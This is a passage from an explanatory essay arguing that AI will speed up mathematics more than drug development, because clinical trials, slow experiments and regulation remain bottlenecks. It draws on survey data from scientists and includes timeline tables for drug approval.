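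Scannell asks why AI would raise the industry's productivity when DNA sequencing, genetically modified animals and X-ray images of protein structures did not. He told Lubroth that computation in biology is often limited by data rather than algorithms, and that new data are often slow to produce. New drugs would also still have to compete with cheap generics and be shown to be safe, whether people or AI did the research.

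The trial results so far can't settle whether AI will bring medicines sooner. Only a handful of AI-discovered drugs have completed Phase II, and researchers designed them years ago with much weaker systems than those of 2026. The results are evidence of how useful AI is as a tool for chemists, but they provide very little evidence of how well it could do a biologist's work.

### Why mathematics went differently

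Mathematics shows how fast a field can move when it has no equivalent of a clinical trial. AI has already solved some open problems in mathematics, and AI companies now use new proofs to show what their models can do. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery and laboratory biology have not sped up nearly as much.

The table compares the obstacles a new result faces in mathematics, laboratory biology and drug development.

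| | Mathematics | Laboratory biology | New drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people check a result | Formal rules | Experiments on cells and animals | Trials in patients |
| Typical length of an experiment | None needed | Days to months | Months to years |
| Outside permission | None | Ethics review for animal studies | Ethics review and a regulator |
| Role of older results | Help to prove new ones | Help to plan new experiments | Also compete as cheap generics |

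The argument from drugs fails for mathematics, which doesn't depend on similar slow steps. Once a mathematician has a correct proof, the work is finished, with no need to recruit volunteers for a trial. Older theorems also don't make a new one less valuable, whereas a cheap ulcer drug reduces the value of a new one. The argument would have led people to expect little from AI in a field where AI has already solved open problems.

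But a new proof is a discovery, and any practical use comes later. AI has made drug research faster too, if progress is measured by the number of promising targets and molecules found. If a new theorem eventually leads to a better medical scanner, engineers will still have to build the scanner and hospitals will have to buy it. AI's results in mathematics are evidence that it can do very difficult intellectual work, which some sceptics doubted, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon such work changes people's lives.

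Most sciences lie somewhere between mathematics and drug development. A September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group, gives some idea of what is happening in them. It combines a survey of 637 scientists with an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini model. According to Hall, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

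These are scientists' own impressions, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Fewer than half said that their bottleneck had moved downstream. Still, the answers are what we would expect if AI made ideas easier to generate and left experiments as slow as before. A longer list of hypotheses is useful if scientists have a good way to pick the best ones. Otherwise, a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year learns about as much from a list of 100 as from a list of 20.

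Checking AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves ten hours and spends three checking still gains seven. The greater difficulty is claims that reading alone cannot check. Mihai Codreanu, one of the report's lead authors, contrasted a proof, which formal rules can verify, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system.

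Robots could do more of this testing, but the Stanford scientist James Zou, quoted by Hall, says they can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments with animals are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. Better robots would remove some of the delay, but cells would still take as long to grow and animals as long to age.

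The argument therefore applies better to particular steps than to whole fields. Parts of drug discovery, such as predicting a protein's shape, have more in common with mathematics than with a Phase III trial. A new battery material would need laboratory and factory tests but no clinical trials, so AI would probably shorten its development more than a drug's. Progress will probably be slowest where people have to wait for a result in the human body or persuade many organisations to change together.

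### Why patients may benefit years after science is automated

Suppose that at the start of 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of biology and immediately picks a target and designs a candidate. Preclinical testing takes a year. The next table shows when the drug would be approved, and what would happen if that candidate failed halfway through trials and researchers used the results to choose another.

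| Time in trials and review | First candidate succeeds | First fails halfway, second succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2037 | 2042 |
| 4 years | 2033 | 2036 |

If trials stay at their present length, patients will benefit at least nine years after science is automated. Halving the time in trials brings the drug forward by four years if the first candidate works and by six if it fails. If each drug takes about a year, as Amodei assumes, researchers could try three in a row and still have an approved drug by the start of 2031. The dispute over his forecast is therefore largely about how long trials take and how many attempts are needed, and a more intelligent system doesn't automatically reduce either.

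Companies could shorten the wait after a failure by testing several candidates at once, provided that the candidates didn't all rely on the same mistaken idea. Patients in trials would also benefit before approval if the drug worked. A new use for an existing drug could reach patients much sooner. But before an approved drug can reach everyone with the disease, manufacturers have to make enough of it, and insurers or governments have to pay for it. Amodei points out that people generally do get medicines once they exist, more reliably than they get many other technologies. In the Patel interview he was less confident about poor countries, and even about rural Mississippi.

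A forecaster can therefore be right about when AI will automate science and still be wrong about when health will improve. If AI automated biology in 2028, for example, it might still not have led to an approved drug by 2032. Forecasters should date the two events separately and say how long they expect the trials in between to take.

The delay can mislead sceptics as well, because most drugs approved in 2032 will have entered trials in the early or mid-2020s. Phase II success rates would give an earlier sign of whether AI was choosing better drugs. The time between a first human dose and a Phase II result would show whether trials were getting faster.

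If regulators wait for a backlog of excellent drug candidates before changing how trials work, the first of those candidates will go through the old system. Some changes take many years to agree on, as the attempt to use bone density in osteoporosis trials showed. Anyone who expects AI to automate biology soon therefore has more reason to work on trial reform now.
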